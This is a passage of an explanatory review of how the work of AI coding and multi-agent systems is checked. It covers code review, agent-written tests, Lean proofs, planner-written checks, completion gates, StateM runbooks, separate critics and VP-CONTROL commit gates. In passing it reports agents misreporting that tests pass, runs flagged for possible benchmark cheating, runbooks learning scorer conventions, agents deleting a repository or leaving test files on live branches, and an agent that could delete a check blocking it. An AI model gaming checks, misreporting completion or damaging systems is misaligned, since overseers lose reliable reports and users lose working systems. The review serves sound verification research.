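METR put the agents at a disadvantage by giving them one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. But it also helped them by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally demand. METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review, and it suspects that better prompting would resolve many of the quality problems.

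*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Cognition, describes 150 tasks written by more than 20 open-source maintainers, who specified what they would require before merging a patch. Some requirements are blockers, and a patch that misses any of them scores zero. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. These scores also reflect style and other lesser criteria, so the share of patches that met every blocking requirement may be higher.

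One of the tasks shows what a test of behaviour can miss. The task was to add a function that would print every warning in a C++ program. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will move. The maintainer therefore required correct use of the function before the code could be merged.

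Grading code quality takes judgement, so FrontierCode uses a language model to score each patch against written instructions. Cognition, the company that made the benchmark, reports that its false-positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. That figure comes from Cognition's own analysis, and the company does not plan to publish the tasks.

### Tests written by the agent

On a benchmark, someone else has written the tests in F. In a live project, the tests often don't exist until someone fixes the bug, so the agent writes part of the predicate used to check its own work. If the agent has misunderstood the issue, its code and its tests can contain the same mistake. A shared specification causes the same problem in Melliar-Smith's account of fault tolerance.

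Agents' tests are also often weak. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files in 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, looking for test oracles, the statements that compare a result with the expected one. A test without an oracle fails only if something crashes. Banik found weak oracles or no explicit ones in 80.2% of the changes. A project that requires every pull request to include a test file would accept many of these changes.

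Pull requests with strong oracles were merged less often overall, but after Banik adjusted for agent, size, task type, language and project popularity, their odds of being merged were 1.28 times as high. This comparison is observational, so it cannot show that the oracles caused the difference.

FrontierCode's grader runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they must fail, a simple check that any project could adopt. It catches tests that pass regardless of what the code does, but not a test that only checks whether a new function exists. Such a test fails on the old code and passes on the new code even if the function returns wrong results.

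Running relevant existing tests helps, but a pass is still unreliable. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs by the model Qwen3.6-27B and compared the first test that passed in each run with the benchmark's hidden tests.

| What the agent ran | Share of runs | Patches that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| The file or module that holds the hidden tests | 52% | 72% |
| Other tests in the repository | 21% | 60% |
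| Only a script of its own | 5% | 60% |
| Could not be classified | 22% | 70% |

Even when the agent ran the right file, 28% of its patches failed, presumably because its copy did not yet contain the new tests. An agent's report that its tests passed is therefore poor evidence that it has finished, and a merge gate should run its own tests.

### What decides real merges

Maintainers merge most agent pull requests, but the rate depends heavily on the agent. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 agent pull requests in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Maintainers merged 71% overall, ranging from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI Codex, which accounted for almost two thirds of the pull requests studied. They merged 84% of documentation changes, the highest rate for any type of change, compared with 64% of bug fixes and 55% of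 performance improvements.

Failed checks had the clearest connection with whether a pull request was merged. Each additional failed check went with about 15% lower odds of a merge. In a random pair of one unmerged and one merged pull request, the unmerged one is 24 percentage points more likely than the merged one to have more failed checks. The difference is 17 points for lines changed and 10 for files changed. Ehsani and colleagues' regression suggests that size matters little once the other factors are included, since 1,000 more lines lower the odds by only about 0.3%.

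They also sampled 600 rejected pull requests across the five agents. They could still open 562 of them and assigned each of those a main reason for rejection.

| Main reason for rejection | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful human interaction | 228 |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed build or tests | 99 |
| Unwanted feature, no functional content, wrong description or wrong branch | 46 |
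| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 |
| Ignored a reviewer's instructions, or raised licence concerns | 13 |

A rejection is therefore weak evidence that the code was wrong. Reviewers found incorrect or incomplete code in only 34 cases, and many of the other pull requests may have contained good code that duplicated another pull request or that nobody read.

A repository's earlier experience with agents also affects whether a new pull request is merged. Qi and colleagues identified 1,262 performance fixes by agents in 582 repositories, and maintainers had merged 57% of those that were closed. Acceptance rose from 31–37% to 70% as the agent's track record in the repository improved, and from 33% to 84% as the share of other agent pull requests the repository had previously merged increased. Merged fixes deleted a larger share of the lines they changed than fixes closed without merging, but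 Qi and colleagues found no difference between the two groups in the tests, the measurements or the type of fix.

An agent's past pull requests are evidence of how often it is wrong, so relying on its track record is reasonable up to a point. But that record is weak evidence about an unusual change, and relying on it puts correct work from new agents at a disadvantage.

A merge doesn't establish that a fix works, either. Of the 30 merged fixes that Qi and colleagues re-ran, 18 delivered the claimed improvement by their criterion, 3 improved speed by less than claimed, and 9 gave no significant gain or slowed the program. They also re-ran 23 rejected fixes that had reported a measurement, and only 6 of those claims held up. The two groups aren't directly comparable because Qi and colleagues selected them in different ways and tested the rejected fixes in a small pilot, mostly on workloads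 that an agent had built.

Two earlier studies cited by Qi and colleagues support a similar reading of merge rates. Watanabe and colleagues (2025) found that maintainers merged most Claude Code pull requests, but that people had revised nearly half of the merged ones first. The merge rate therefore partly reflects human repair work. Cynthia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,210 merged bug fixes and found that being merged was a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

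### Review as a limit on throughput

An automated check can run on every pull request, but maintainers have a fixed number of hours. Suppose maintainers can review 30 pull requests a week and agents open 50. If 10 fail CI, 40 still need a reviewer, so the backlog grows by 10 a week, and by more if agents work faster.

A project in this position can leave pull requests waiting, close some unread, or merge some unread. Waiting and closing raise the false-rejection rate, while merging unread work raises the false-approval rate to that of the tests alone. Both seem to happen in practice. The 228 pull requests without meaningful human interaction in Ehsani and colleagues' sample were rejected unread, and Duma and colleagues (2026), also cited by Qi and colleagues, found that most agent pull requests receive no human review.

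Projects can reduce reviewers' work by automatically rejecting duplicates and limiting the size of each change. One maintainer in Ehsani and colleagues' sample turned down a pull request as too much to review and asked for smaller ones. But splitting a change doesn't reduce the total amount of code, so it helps mainly when the smaller changes are easier to judge or discard. A check strong enough to let reviewers skip most of the text would reduce their work more.

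### What a proof checker guarantees

Machine-checked proof comes closest to such a check. In a proof assistant such as Lean 4, the author writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the definitions, the hypotheses and any axioms the author has assumed. Unlike a test, a proof covers every case the statement describes.

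Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026), in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, used a team of AI agents to write a large proof of this kind. The subject was matrix-product states, a compact way to describe quantum states of a chain of particles. A set of square matrices A¹, A², ..., one for each state a single particle can take, determines the state of a chain of any length N. Each coefficient of that state is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of a product of N of these matrices:

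```
coefficient of (i₁, i₂, ..., i_N) = tr(A^i₁ A^i₂ ... A^i_N)
```

Different matrices can describe the same states. The theorem states that two sets A and B in a certain standard form give the same state for every N exactly when an invertible matrix X exists with

```
B^i = X A^i X⁻¹   for every i
```

One direction has a short proof. If the equation holds, each X⁻¹ in the product cancels the X next to it, and the outer pair cancels because rotating the factors does not change the trace. The other direction takes up most of a formal development of about 62,000 lines in 233 files.

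An orchestrating agent divided the work among three to five others at a time and gave each its own set of files. While an agent wrote, Lean reported errors in the file it was editing. The orchestrator then merged the results and ran a full build of the combined library, which is necessary because changing a definition in one file can break a proof in another that nobody touched. The software did not stop agents from editing files assigned to others, so the build also protected against that.

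A gate for proofs has to reject placeholders and list the axioms that each theorem uses, because a successful build doesn't show that the proofs are complete. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof, and the file still compiles, with a warning. An author can also assume a result as an axiom. The agents did this in the first weeks with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result that Lean's mathematical library lacked, and proved it later. The finished proof of the main theorem contained no placeholders.

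Proof checkers can also reject valid proofs. Lean stops when a proof exceeds a limit on computing steps, so a badly organised proof can fail even if it is correct. In one case, the agents had to split a proof into smaller lemmas, which reduced the number of steps roughly sixfold.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the statement in the file. It would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, a statement that is true only because no such primes exist. Lu, Tjoa and Cirac warn of such empty proofs and describe several subtler cases in which their agents proved something other than the intended theorem.

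The most expensive case was an extra hypothesis. The matrices can be rescaled and transformed to satisfy either of two conditions, in which † denotes the conjugate transpose and I the identity matrix:

```
Σ A^i (A^i)† = I        or        Σ (A^i)† A^i = I
```

Most sets of matrices cannot satisfy both conditions at once. The agents assumed both, which made the theorem easier to prove but restricted it to a much smaller class. Every step was valid. Many later lemmas depended on the assumption, so removing it meant reorganising much of the earlier work.

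Another error concerned repeated blocks. The matrices in the standard form can contain several copies of the same block, each with a weight μ, and at length N their joint contribution is multiplied by the sum of the Nth powers of the weights. The agents treated this sum as if it behaved like a single power or converged to a nonzero limit. With two copies weighted +1 and −1, the sum is 1 + (−1)^N, which is 2 for even N and 0 for odd N, so it never converges. The proof therefore missed cases the theorem is supposed to cover.

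An overly general statement also creates unnecessary work. If it doesn't exclude cases of no interest, such as a chain with no particles or matrices with no rows, the agents have to handle them. In one such episode, they wrote about 2,000 lines of Lean code that became unnecessary once the statement assumed at least one particle and at least one row.

To make these errors visible, the project kept a blueprint, a roughly 150-page document that states each definition and theorem in ordinary mathematical language and links it to the Lean code. A program checked that every link led to an existing item and that proofs marked as finished were finished. A model verifier compared the meaning of the Lean statements with the blueprint and the published papers. It also commented on each proposed change to the repository, and a second agent made corrections until no comments remained or five rounds had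 passed. Sometimes the Lean statement was right and the blueprint was out of date, so a mismatch did not show which of the two was wrong.

People then reviewed the blueprint in six rounds, with help from other review agents. They found 10 to 30 issues in each round, mostly missing hypotheses, mismatched definitions and claims that were too general. No person wrote any Lean code; the supervisors pointed out where a statement differed from the intended one, and the agents rewrote the proofs.

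This arrangement eases the throughput problem because the reviewers' work grows with the number of definitions and statements, not with the length of the proofs. It still requires people who know exactly what the statements should be. Cirac co-wrote the papers the theorem comes from, and few projects can ask someone like that to review their specifications. The count of issues includes only those the reviewers noticed. Counting the misstatements they missed would take a separate audit of the accepted theorems.

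The extra hypothesis caused problems because the agents built on it before anyone questioned it. A project that formalises a theorem, or writes a specification for code, can avoid some of those problems by having a person approve the definitions and main statements before agents start the proofs.

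## Checking subtask results and claims that a task is finished

VeriMAP also fixes the acceptance criteria before work starts, but a language model writes them. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which splits a task among several agents. Later agents build on the results of earlier ones, and the shared state is the set of results accepted so far.

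### One task from plan to answer

A planner model breaks the task into subtasks and records which ones need results from others. For each subtask, it writes the instructions, the names and format of the inputs and outputs, and a set of checks. Each check is either a short Python program or a criterion in plain language. A cheaper model, the executor, then does the subtask without seeing the overall task. Its result has to pass every check. A Python interpreter runs the Python checks, and another call to the executor's model judges the plain-language ones.

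One of Xu and colleagues' examples is an olympiad problem about this equation:

```
(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0
```

The problem asks whether some real number x is never a solution, whatever the value of a. The first subtask solves the equation for a:

```
a = −(x⁴ + x³ − 2x²) / (x⁴ − 3x² − 4)
```

The second subtask finds that the denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2. The third has to turn this into a final answer, and the executor wrongly copied both numbers. The numerator is also zero at −2. Substituting −2 into the original equation gives 0 = 0, so −2 is a solution for every a. Substituting 2 gives 16 = 0, so 2 is never a solution.

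The planner's check for the third subtask puts each proposed number into the original equation and rejects it if the result is zero or still contains *a*. It rejected −2 with a message that −2 is always a root. After receiving that message, the executor tried again and returned 2, which passed. A comparison system with a general model verifier accepted both numbers because both make the denominator zero.

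The Python check caught the error because it used the original equation instead of relying on the previous step. But it tests only the numbers in the answer, so an empty list would pass.

An executor gets three attempts at a subtask, and each retry includes feedback from the previous attempt. If all three fail, the planner uses the old plan and a record of the failure to write a new plan with new checks. Work restarts from the beginning of the new plan. The system reports failure after five rounds without a result.

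### How much the checks improved results

Xu and colleagues used gpt-4.1 as the planner and the smaller gpt-4o-mini as the executor and verifier. The planner had no access to the benchmarks' own tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | gpt-4.1 alone | Plan without checks | Plan with general verifier | VeriMAP | VeriMAP without replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions on news articles) | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 75.4 |
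| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 | 91.2 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 | 31.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 | 89.2 |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 | 32.0 |

VeriMAP scores highest on every benchmark, but its lead over gpt-4.1 working alone is small except on MultiHopRAG. The 4-point lead on BigCodeBench-Hard is a difference of three tasks out of 74. Splitting the work without checks scored lower than gpt-4.1 alone on all five benchmarks, so much of the checks' benefit comes from offsetting the loss caused by splitting the work and giving the pieces to a weaker model.

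The general verifier checks only whether a result fits the subtask's instructions. VeriMAP clearly outperformed the system using this verifier on the programming and mathematics benchmarks, but only VeriMAP had fixed output formats and named values, so its checks alone may not explain the whole difference.

Replanning accounts for about 9 points on each of the two hardest benchmarks. With the general verifier, it added 5 points on Olympiads and nothing on BigCodeBench-Hard, where that verifier rejected so little that the system rarely replanned.

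The benefit also depends on the planner. With OpenAI's o3 as planner, VeriMAP solved 68.4% of the Olympiads tasks, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone. But with Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, it answered 64.6% of the MultiHopRAG questions, while Claude Sonnet 4 alone answered 84.4%.

### When the planner writes a weak or mistaken check

Xu and colleagues also counted how often the final verdicts were wrong.

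| Benchmark | Wrong result approved: VeriMAP | Wrong result approved: general verifier | Correct result rejected: VeriMAP | Correct result rejected: general verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 21.2% | 18.8% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| HumanEval | 2.1% | 13.5% | 18.6% | 0.7% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 23.0% | 71.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K | 6.4% | 12.8% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Olympiads | 55.4% | 65.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

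These percentages appear to be shares of all tasks. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the general verifier's false approvals (71.6%) and that system's correct programs (28.4%) add up to exactly 100%, which would mean that the verifier approved every program. The HumanEval figures fit this reading less well, so the reading is tentative.

If it is right, VeriMAP approved a wrong answer on 55.4% of the Olympiads tasks and a correct one on about 40%, so about 58% of the answers it approved were wrong. The retries help explain this, because they remove the mistakes that the checks can detect, and the wrong answers left are mostly ones that the checks accept.

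On the programming benchmarks, the checks were stricter and rejected more correct results. VeriMAP ran about 14 Python checks per task on BigCodeBench-Hard and rejected a result if any check failed. If each check had an independent 2% chance of rejecting a correct result, 14 checks would reject about 25% of correct results.

As with mistaken software tests, a false rejection can lead the executor to spoil a correct result. After three failures, the system may also discard a sound plan. Replanning can also lead the system to accept a wrong result, because the planner writes new checks with each new plan, and a demanding but correct check can disappear after the executor fails it. Keeping the final answer's checks fixed across plans would prevent this, but it would also preserve any mistakes in them.

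On MultiHopRAG, nearly all the checks were in plain language, and VeriMAP approved slightly more wrong answers than the general verifier did. Writing specific criteria in advance seems to help less when the same model does the work and judges whether it meets them.

Correct-looking results can also combine into a wrong answer. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) traces a plan for answering a question that asks for the son of the Italian navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The correct answer is Sebastian Cabot. The plan's first step correctly found Esparza's birthplace in Mexico, but the second returned an unrelated person's name. The third looked for an explorer of "the region" found in the second step and returned James Cook.

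Each result passed its own checks because it was not empty, had the expected type and appeared in a retrieved text. No check compared the steps with each other. A rule that the third step needs a region, not a person, would have stopped the run there without a model call. VeriMAP's named inputs and outputs make such a rule possible, but only if the planner declares a type more specific than "text".

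### Separating the claim from its acceptance

A task's completion status is also part of the shared state, because once a system reports that a task is finished, other agents may start the next job and people may stop watching. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which the agent that does the work can only propose that the task is finished.

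At the start, the system records the objective, the success criteria and who is responsible. When the worker believes the task is finished, it submits a claim and a record of the evidence. The claim states whether the work is complete or partial and lists unresolved questions. The record must include what is missing as well as what supports the claim.

A separate verifier, which can read the work but not change it, then applies an acceptance predicate with 11 conditions to the claim. The claim must match the current objective, declare the work complete, have a clear owner and come with enough evidence. The facts it relies on must be up to date, and no blocker, veto or unfinished recovery may remain. The other conditions include whether verification ran in the required mode. All 11 must hold, so a missing record has the same effect as a failed condition.

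The verifier's outcome is one of the following:

- Success releases the task as complete.
- Blocked means that the claim is not acceptable yet but the work can continue. The system has to name an owner and a next action before the worker can submit again.
- Failed means that the current line of work cannot safely continue within its scope.
- Skipped means that verification ran without releasing the claim, and the system has not yet decided what to do next.

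Recording skipped claims separately keeps them in the statistics without counting them as successes. The coordinating agent can't override the gate. If a worker reports that a fault is only partly fixed, the coordinator is not allowed to present the task as complete.

The verifier is read-only so that the record stays clear. If it repaired a failed patch and logged only a success, a later reader could not tell whether the worker's version had been acceptable, and nobody would have checked the repair.

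Most of the conditions check that the record is complete and current. The main basis for judging whether the work is correct is the evidence, which other agents gather or the worker supplies. A worker could run only the easy tests and submit a complete, current record of them, so the verifier needs a rule about which tests count.

### What the completion records can support

Nguyen and Tran report that 99.5% of verification events with a known outcome (1,791 of 1,800) ended in success. They stress that this is not a task success rate, because one task can produce several events. Of the 1,801 total events, 1,762 came from one reporting source, and only 17 were from production use.

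The gate blocked eight of those 17 production events and passed the other nine. That pass rate of about half is far below 99.5%, but 17 events are too few to estimate the gate's pass rate in production. Of the 69 production tasks in the records, 11 had at least one verification event. Four tasks were completed, and all four had gone through the gate.

This is evidence that the mechanism ran and left a record people can inspect. Nobody independently reviewed the accepted claims, so we don't know how many were correct, and there was no version without the gate for comparison. The system never had to roll back real work, so its recovery procedure is untested.

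The most useful measurement may come from a second checker that ran in shadow mode, recording verdicts without enforcing them. It applied rules to 2,044 samples and flagged 518 as blocked or risky, but only two of those warnings were correct by the system's own records. If it had controlled acceptance, it would have held up hundreds of claims without cause. Nguyen and Tran kept it advisory. Its overall agreement with the recorded outcomes was 98.6%, but that figure is high only because so few claims had been blocked.

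### StateM's gate between phases

A gate at the end of a task can catch a missing step too late to repair it easily. *StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts gates between phases of the work, such as planning, implementation, testing and handoff. A file called a runbook lists the phases, the permitted moves between them, the instructions for each phase and the checks for leaving it. Within a phase, the agent decides how to work.

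To move on, the agent names the phase it wants to enter. The software then does the following, in order:

1. It confirms that the runbook permits a move from the current phase to that one.
2. It runs the current phase's exit checks.
3. It carries out the current phase's closing actions, such as saving progress.
4. It checks any conditions attached to this particular move and runs its associated actions.
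5. If every required step has succeeded, it records the new phase.
6. It opens the new phase and loads its instructions.

If any of the first four steps fails, the run stays in its current phase, with a record of what went wrong. The agent can then make repairs and request the move again. The closing actions run before the last set of conditions are checked, so a refused move can still leave changes behind. Qin and colleagues note that StateM can't generally undo these actions' effects on outside systems, and they advise making the actions safe to repeat.

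The strength of this gate depends on what the runbook counts as a check. The software can run a command and examine the result, which gives reproducible evidence. It can also wait for a human decision or ask a model for a review. But some checks only require the agent to tick off a list or state that it has met a requirement, which leaves a useful record of the agent's claims without verifying them. A badly written runbook could therefore let a run pass every exit check on the agent's word alone.

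StateM can also intervene when the agent tries to stop early. It lets the agent stop if the run has reached a final phase or is waiting for something outside the agent's control. Otherwise, it returns the unmet requirements and prompts the agent to continue. An agent that cannot meet a requirement could go on indefinitely, so operators still need limits on time and retries.

### What the Terminal-Bench scores measure

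Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Qin and colleagues ran each task five times. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 92.1% of runs with StateM, compared with a published score of 83.1% without it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, scored 95.3% with the same runbook, compared with 84.9%. Reviewers flagged nine successful GPT-5.6 runs for possible cheating. Qin and colleagues agree that four should not count, which lowers the score to 94.4%. Counting all nine as failures lowers it to 93.3%.

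One task shows how a check could produce such gains. The agent has to set up a server so that a web page changes when someone pushes new code to it. GPT-5.5 could configure each part, but without StateM it failed all five runs because it didn't reliably test the parts together. With StateM, all five runs succeeded. The agent couldn't leave the verification phase until it had downloaded a copy of the code, changed it, pushed the change and loaded the page. If the test disturbed the server, the agent also had to restore the required final state.

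Such cases make it plausible that the checks helped, but the scores measure the whole system. The runbook also contained instructions, background knowledge and repair procedures, mostly written by GPT-5.5 after it studied earlier failures on the same benchmark. Qin and colleagues did not test the runbook with its checks removed. They also took the 83.1% comparison score from published results for an earlier version of the agent software instead of running a new comparison under matched conditions.

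Learning from benchmark failures can add the scorer's conventions to the runbook. In some DNA editing tasks, several insertion points were valid, but the benchmark accepted only the leftmost, a rule the task description did not mention. The runbook picked up this rule from repeated feedback, without any access to the scoring code. Following the rule raises the score but doesn't improve the work for anyone who doesn't share the convention.

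Tests on other models and tasks suggest that much of the benefit comes from matching the runbook closely to the work. The unchanged runbook lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 82.7% to 82.0%, while a version adapted to that model raised it to 88.1%. On BusinessBench, a set of office and software tasks, new runbooks raised success on unseen instances only from 84.4% to 85.8%. Results improved by 12.2 points on budget approvals but got worse on two other kinds of task. One of these was changing existing code, where the runbook stressed backward compatibility and neglected the changes the task required.

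The person or model that writes the runbook therefore largely determines what StateM's gate can achieve. The agent may propose stricter checks during a run, but Qin and colleagues recommend that it need special permission to remove a required check. The operator has to enforce that restriction separately, because the runbook is an ordinary file in the agent's workspace and a stuck agent could otherwise delete the check that stopped it.

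### Self-checking compared with a separate critic

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding verification to a coding agent. A different team ran the airline test. The study used seven models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, with three runs per task. Without added verification, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks.

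| Added verification | Change on Terminal-Bench, in points | Change on SWE-bench, in points | Cost relative to none (Terminal-Bench; SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to check, given at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08; 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12; 0.85–0.89 |
| Self-check when the agent tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76; 1.48–1.56 (versions that refuse completion) |
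| Review by a separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25; 1.00–1.04 |

The ranges cover the different versions of each design, averaged over the seven models. With so few tasks, small differences between versions mean little. The critic's advantage over self-checking is clearer on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench, where the best self-check came within half a point of the best critic but cost much more.

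Without reminders, agents seldom checked their work. On Terminal-Bench, only 6% to 14% of the turns in which they edited files were followed by a recognised check before the next edit or the end of the run. When reminded, they ran some kind of check, but not always the relevant test. In one task to speed up a database query, the agent confirmed that its new query returned the same results but did not check whether it met the time limit.

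Running the deliverable can also break it, as two models did on another server task. Qwen3.7-Max deleted a repository to prepare for a second test and removed a script that the server needed. Kimi-K2.7-Code pushed test files to the live branches and left them there. Both runs failed, while runs of the same task without the extra checks passed. Testing on a disposable copy would avoid this damage, if the copy behaves like the original.

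The critic was another model, Qwen3.7-Plus. It began with an empty context and received the task, the agent's changes and, in some versions, the full record of the agent's work. It could run programs in the agent's workspace but was not allowed to modify the deliverable. It sent its findings to the agent, which then made repairs.

In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern to find dates in log lines, tested it and declared the job finished. The critic tried a line with the date before the network address, which the pattern missed. In another, Qwen3.7-Max translated a COBOL program into Python and compared the two on valid and invalid transactions. The critic tested a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign, which the COBOL format does not have. In both tasks, the critic contributed a test case that the worker had not tried, which is more useful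 than an opinion about the same evidence. Both workers could reproduce the failure and fix it, and both runs passed.

This gate is weaker than Nguyen and Tran's read-only verifier. With a single round of review, no critic checks the revisions the agent makes after the critic's report. The report also comes late. In one run, the critic correctly found that a program did not clean up after a cancelled task, but the time limit expired before the agent fixed the program.

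More review improved accuracy, but with quickly diminishing returns. In a test on Terminal-Bench, one critic and one round gave 62.7% accuracy at $0.47 per run, while four rounds gave 66.1% at $0.77. Four critics working in parallel gave 65.8% at $0.62, which was cheaper than four rounds because the agent could address all their findings in one revision. A second round can also lower accuracy. It raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

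### When a judge repeats the worker's mistake

When Zhang and colleagues added the critic, they changed several things at once by using a different model with an empty context and its own instructions. Their results give little support to the idea that the critic must come from a different model family. On Terminal-Bench, the two Qwen models gained more on average from the Qwen critic than the other models did. On SWE-bench, however, Kimi-K2.7-Code gained most, by 14 to 21 points, and Qwen3.7-Max gained almost nothing. They did not test a critic that used the worker's own model with an empty context, which would have helped separate the effects of these changes.

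The judge in Afoud and Wu's pilot study was much less independent. Their agents answered questions that require four linked facts. The same small model, with 8 billion parameters, served as both worker and judge, and both saw the same search results. Afoud and Wu argue that such a judge shares the worker's blind spots and is least reliable where the worker is least reliable.

They compared the judge with deterministic checks, such as whether an answer was present, had the right type and was not an error message. Those checks rejected results 24 times, and eight of those rejections led to a different answer that then passed. The judge of results rejected three, and one of those rejections led to a different answer that passed. The comparison is biased towards the deterministic checks, because the judge worked in only one of the five versions and received only results that had already passed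 those checks.

A second judge, which reviewed plans, rejected all five it received because they did not guarantee that two descriptions referred to the same person or place. No plan can guarantee what a search will find, so rewriting the plan could not meet this requirement. After the permitted attempts, the system dropped the plan and worked on the whole question directly. This happened to help, since only one of the 12 runs that followed a plan gave a correct answer, compared with 12 of the 15 that worked without one.

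The pilot's main result also needs careful interpretation. Agents without verification answered none of ten questions, while those with deterministic checks and no planner answered eight correctly and declined two. But the ten runs were five questions asked twice with identical results, so the eight correct answers came from only four distinct questions. The version with checks also blocked identical repeat tool calls. The agents without verification had got stuck repeating such calls, so that rule alone may explain much of the difference.

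No version in the pilot gave a confident wrong answer, so the pilot could not measure whether a judge catches them. Larger models did give such answers in a few exploratory runs, and the judge rejected some that had passed every deterministic check. It rejected them for reasons of meaning, for example because the evidence was about a different person.

The judge made only one correction in the main study, and it was for a different kind of error. The worker had submitted a placeholder instead of an answer. Afoud and Wu then wrote a three-line check that catches the same mistake without a model. They suggest running a judge during development, writing a programmed check for each error it repeatedly finds, and using the judge after deployment only for checks that depend on meaning.

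## Second opinions and fresh evidence: the VP-CONTROL experiments

Afoud and Wu's judge shared both its model and its search results with the worker, so their pilot could not show which did more harm. Zheng, Li and colleagues tested the two effects separately in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026), using VP-CONTROL, a gate design and benchmark for agents that change infrastructure such as databases, job schedulers and access rights. They then tried the gate on a live database, where a check can be correct when it runs but out of date by the time the agent writes.

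### Two verifiers and one stale copy

One task in the benchmark is to migrate a database's schema (the definition of its tables and columns) from version 4 to version 5. The new schema must be compatible, and someone must have approved the change. Suppose the agent reads a record showing that both conditions hold and proposes the migration, but the approver has since withdrawn approval.

The gate can obtain evidence from three views. A is the agent's original reading, A′ is a second interface to the same upstream copy, and B reads a separately maintained copy. If the upstream copy predates the withdrawal of the approval, A and A′ both still show the approval, so two different models that read A′ can each reason correctly and still approve the migration. The database's own rule check doesn't catch this, because for this task it covers only compatibility and repeated execution. Only an up-to-date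 reading from B shows that the approval was withdrawn.

### Changing the model or changing the source

VP-CONTROL has 48 task templates, 12 each for job schedulers, data pipelines, storage systems and access management. Zheng and colleagues generated ten versions of each template and placed each version in six conditions, which gives 2,880 scenarios. One condition has no fault, and each of the others has a different one: only A is stale, A and A′ are both stale, an update is incomplete, an earlier action may or may not have taken effect, or every source is stale. About half of the scenarios with a fault contain a harmful change and the rest contain a harmless one, so a verifier can't infer the right verdict from the fault alone.

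Two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-8B, proposed the actions. Zheng and colleagues tested every gate on the same saved proposals, so no gate received easier cases. They counted a proposal as unsafe if its conditions were false at the moment of execution, or if the action had already taken effect and repeating it would have a further effect. The models made 849 unsafe proposals on the 16 templates reserved for testing.

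Each gate in the main comparison made two verifier calls and approved a proposal only if both calls approved it. In the first call, Qwen3-4B always read A′. In the second, either Qwen3-4B or Phi-4-mini read either A′ or B. The table shows the share of unsafe proposals that passed.

| Second check | All faults | A and A′ stale | Every source stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% | 91.5% | 87.4% |
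| Different model, same source | 62.9% | 81.7% | 75.3% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% | 9.8% | 80.5% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% | 7.3% | 41.4% |

Changing only the source lowered false approvals by 40.9 points (95% interval 33.1 to 47.9), while changing only the model lowered them by 11.3 points (3.8 to 21.5). The source made the most difference when A and A′ were stale, as in the schema example. It made little difference for Qwen3-4B when every source was stale, because B then had the same kind of fault.

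Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with simple programs in place of the models and made the programs' own errors independent. Two different programs still approved 65.9% of unsafe proposals when they shared a source, compared with 22.8% when one read B, so the benefit of a second source doesn't depend on these two language models. The size of the benefit partly reflects the benchmark's design, in which B lags behind the true state only 10% of the time, except in the condition where everything is stale. A company whose shared copy is rarely out of date would gain less from a second source.

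The independent source also led to more false rejections. Qwen3-4B rejected 12.1% of safe proposals when given A′ and 26.5% when given B. Phi-4-mini rejected 31.4% and 62.8%, so some of its apparent success at catching unsafe proposals came from rejecting most proposals.

The result reversed on another kind of task. Zheng and colleagues took 240 questions from FinQA, a set of calculations based on financial tables, and corrupted some of the tables in the shared source. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. Qwen3-4B approved 17% of the unsafe answers when it read the corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one. Neither model could judge the calculations well enough for a correct table to help. All the models in these experiments had 10 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models would probably make better use of B, but even they can't detect a withdrawn approval from a copy that doesn't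 record the withdrawal.

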